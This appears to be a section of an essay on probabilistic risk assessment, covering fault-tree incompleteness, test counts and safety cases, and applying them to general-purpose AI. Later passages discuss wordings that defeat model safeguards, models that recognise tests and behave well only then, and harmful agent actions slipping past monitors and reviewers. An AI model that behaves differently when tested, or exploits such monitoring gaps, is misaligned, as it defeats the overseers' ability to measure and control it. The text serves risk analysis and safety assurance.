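Whole-system tests provide some protection against causes omitted from the tree, because failures can come from any cause present in the test, including those nobody thought of. If 3,000 tests produce no failure, an omitted cause with probability 10⁻³ becomes implausible. An omitted cause with probability 10⁻⁴ would usually produce no failure in 3,000 tests, even though that probability is a hundred times the tree's result.

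Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose adding the unknown causes to the tree. An OR gate combines the known causes of a system's failure with an extra event called "unknown causes". If K is the probability of failure from known causes and T the probability from all causes, the extra event has probability

U = (T − K)/(1 − K),

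assuming that known and unknown causes occur independently. The analyst calculates K from the tree and estimates T from experience with similar systems. In their example, K averages 0.1 and T averages 0.3, so unknown causes contribute about twice as much as known ones.

One objection is that U is a guess. Everett and Dezfuli note that even the most reliable launch vehicles have failed about once in 200 launches, so a new design is unlikely to do better than one in 500. If the tree for a new rocket gives a failure probability of one in 10,000 and the analyst believes it is one in 500, unknown causes make up 95% of the total. The tree then has almost no effect on the total, which is essentially the analyst's belief. Everett and Dezfuli do use the tree to update T, but the analyst must then also judge what share of the risk the analysis has found.

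Leaving out the extra event is also a guess, because it sets U to zero. NASA's experience contradicts that guess, since early in the Space Shuttle programme the risk assessment had identified only a small fraction of the risk that later emerged. The extra event also lets analysts use successful flights as evidence against frequent unknown causes, whereas those flights barely change a conventional tree. The proposal works best for systems with a long line of predecessors, and a new kind of AI agent has no equivalent of the one in 200.

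### General-purpose AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) applies methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries to general-purpose AI. Assessors trace paths from a model's capabilities to societal harm, estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Bands suit the evidence better than a figure such as 10⁻⁶, because several conditions that the test arithmetic assumes are not met.

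A reactor protection system has a recognisable demand, such as a loss of cooling, whereas a general-purpose model may receive a request for a poem, a software patch or a synthesis route for a poison. The model's failure probability per request therefore depends on the mix of requests, which changes as users learn what works. Suppose a certain wording always defeats the model's safeguards and appears in one in 10 million test requests. If someone publishes it and its share rises to one in 10,000, this failure becomes a thousand times as frequent even though the model hasn't changed. A determined attacker doesn't draw requests at random, so an average failure rate doesn't bound the attacker's chance of success.

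Each update restarts the count of failure-free tests. With monthly releases, testing every version to 10⁻⁶ would take 36 million failure-free tests a year. Developers can automate that many requests, but they then depend on an automated grader, which presents the same difficulty as Littlewood and Strigini's oracle. Old tests can count towards a new version if there is good reason to think it is no worse. In Zhao and colleagues' example, an old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a fatality. If the manufacturer is 99% confident that the update is no less safe, the new version needs about 19 million more. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did. Even 80% confidence could be hard to justify for a retrained model, whose behaviour may change in unexpected ways.

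A more basic problem is that tests provide less evidence about a model that can recognise them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes 3,000 tests, only about 300 of them provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the 95% upper bound on its failure probability rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no bound. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, and the tester rarely knows the recognition rate well enough to correct for it.

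In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose limiting what a foundation model can do. They note that a high benchmark score doesn't establish that a car or drone containing the model behaves safely. In their design, the model helps interpret the scene and suggest plans but doesn't control the vehicle directly. A monitor checks for unsafe behaviour and can hand control to a simpler, verified controller. Interface specifications state the conditions under which each component should work, and engineers revise them with every new model. This design makes a fault tree more practical, because "the monitor misses an unsafe manoeuvre" is a much narrower event than "the model fails". It is less useful for a chatbot, where the harmful output may be text that no simple controller can check.

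Developers can also put such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems with learned components. Developers using their method record "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim, such as missing hazards or insufficient test coverage, and must answer each one. This addresses incompleteness without inventing a probability for it. But Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating overall confidence as a research topic. Assessors often judge only that a doubt is no longer significant, which does not establish whether the remaining risk is one in 100 or one in a million.

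### Why calculate at all?

Littlewood and Strigini report that some experienced practitioners oppose numerical claims about design faults because they think demanding such numbers wastes resources and tempts developers to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who prefer other safety practices still have to argue that those practices make accidents less frequent, which is a claim about probability.

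A rough tree can also be useful for comparing improvements, even when nobody believes its total. Suppose an AI agent proposes a harmful action in one of 1,000 tasks. An automated monitor misses 5% of these actions, and a human reviewer approves 20% of the ones the monitor misses. This route contributes 10⁻⁵ to the probability of harm per task. Another route, through a tool that the monitor doesn't cover, contributes 2 × 10⁻⁵. Cutting the monitor's miss rate to 0.5% would reduce the total from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Halving the use of the uncovered tool would reduce it to 2 × 10⁻⁵, probably with much less effort.

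The ranking depends on the 20%, which assumes that the reviewer examines each action afresh. A reviewer who trusts the monitor might approve everything it lets through. The monitored route would then contribute 5 × 10⁻⁵ and become the larger problem. The tree makes the 20% explicit, so the developer can check it. Showing the reviewer twenty harmful actions that the monitor missed would be enough to tell 20% from 100%.
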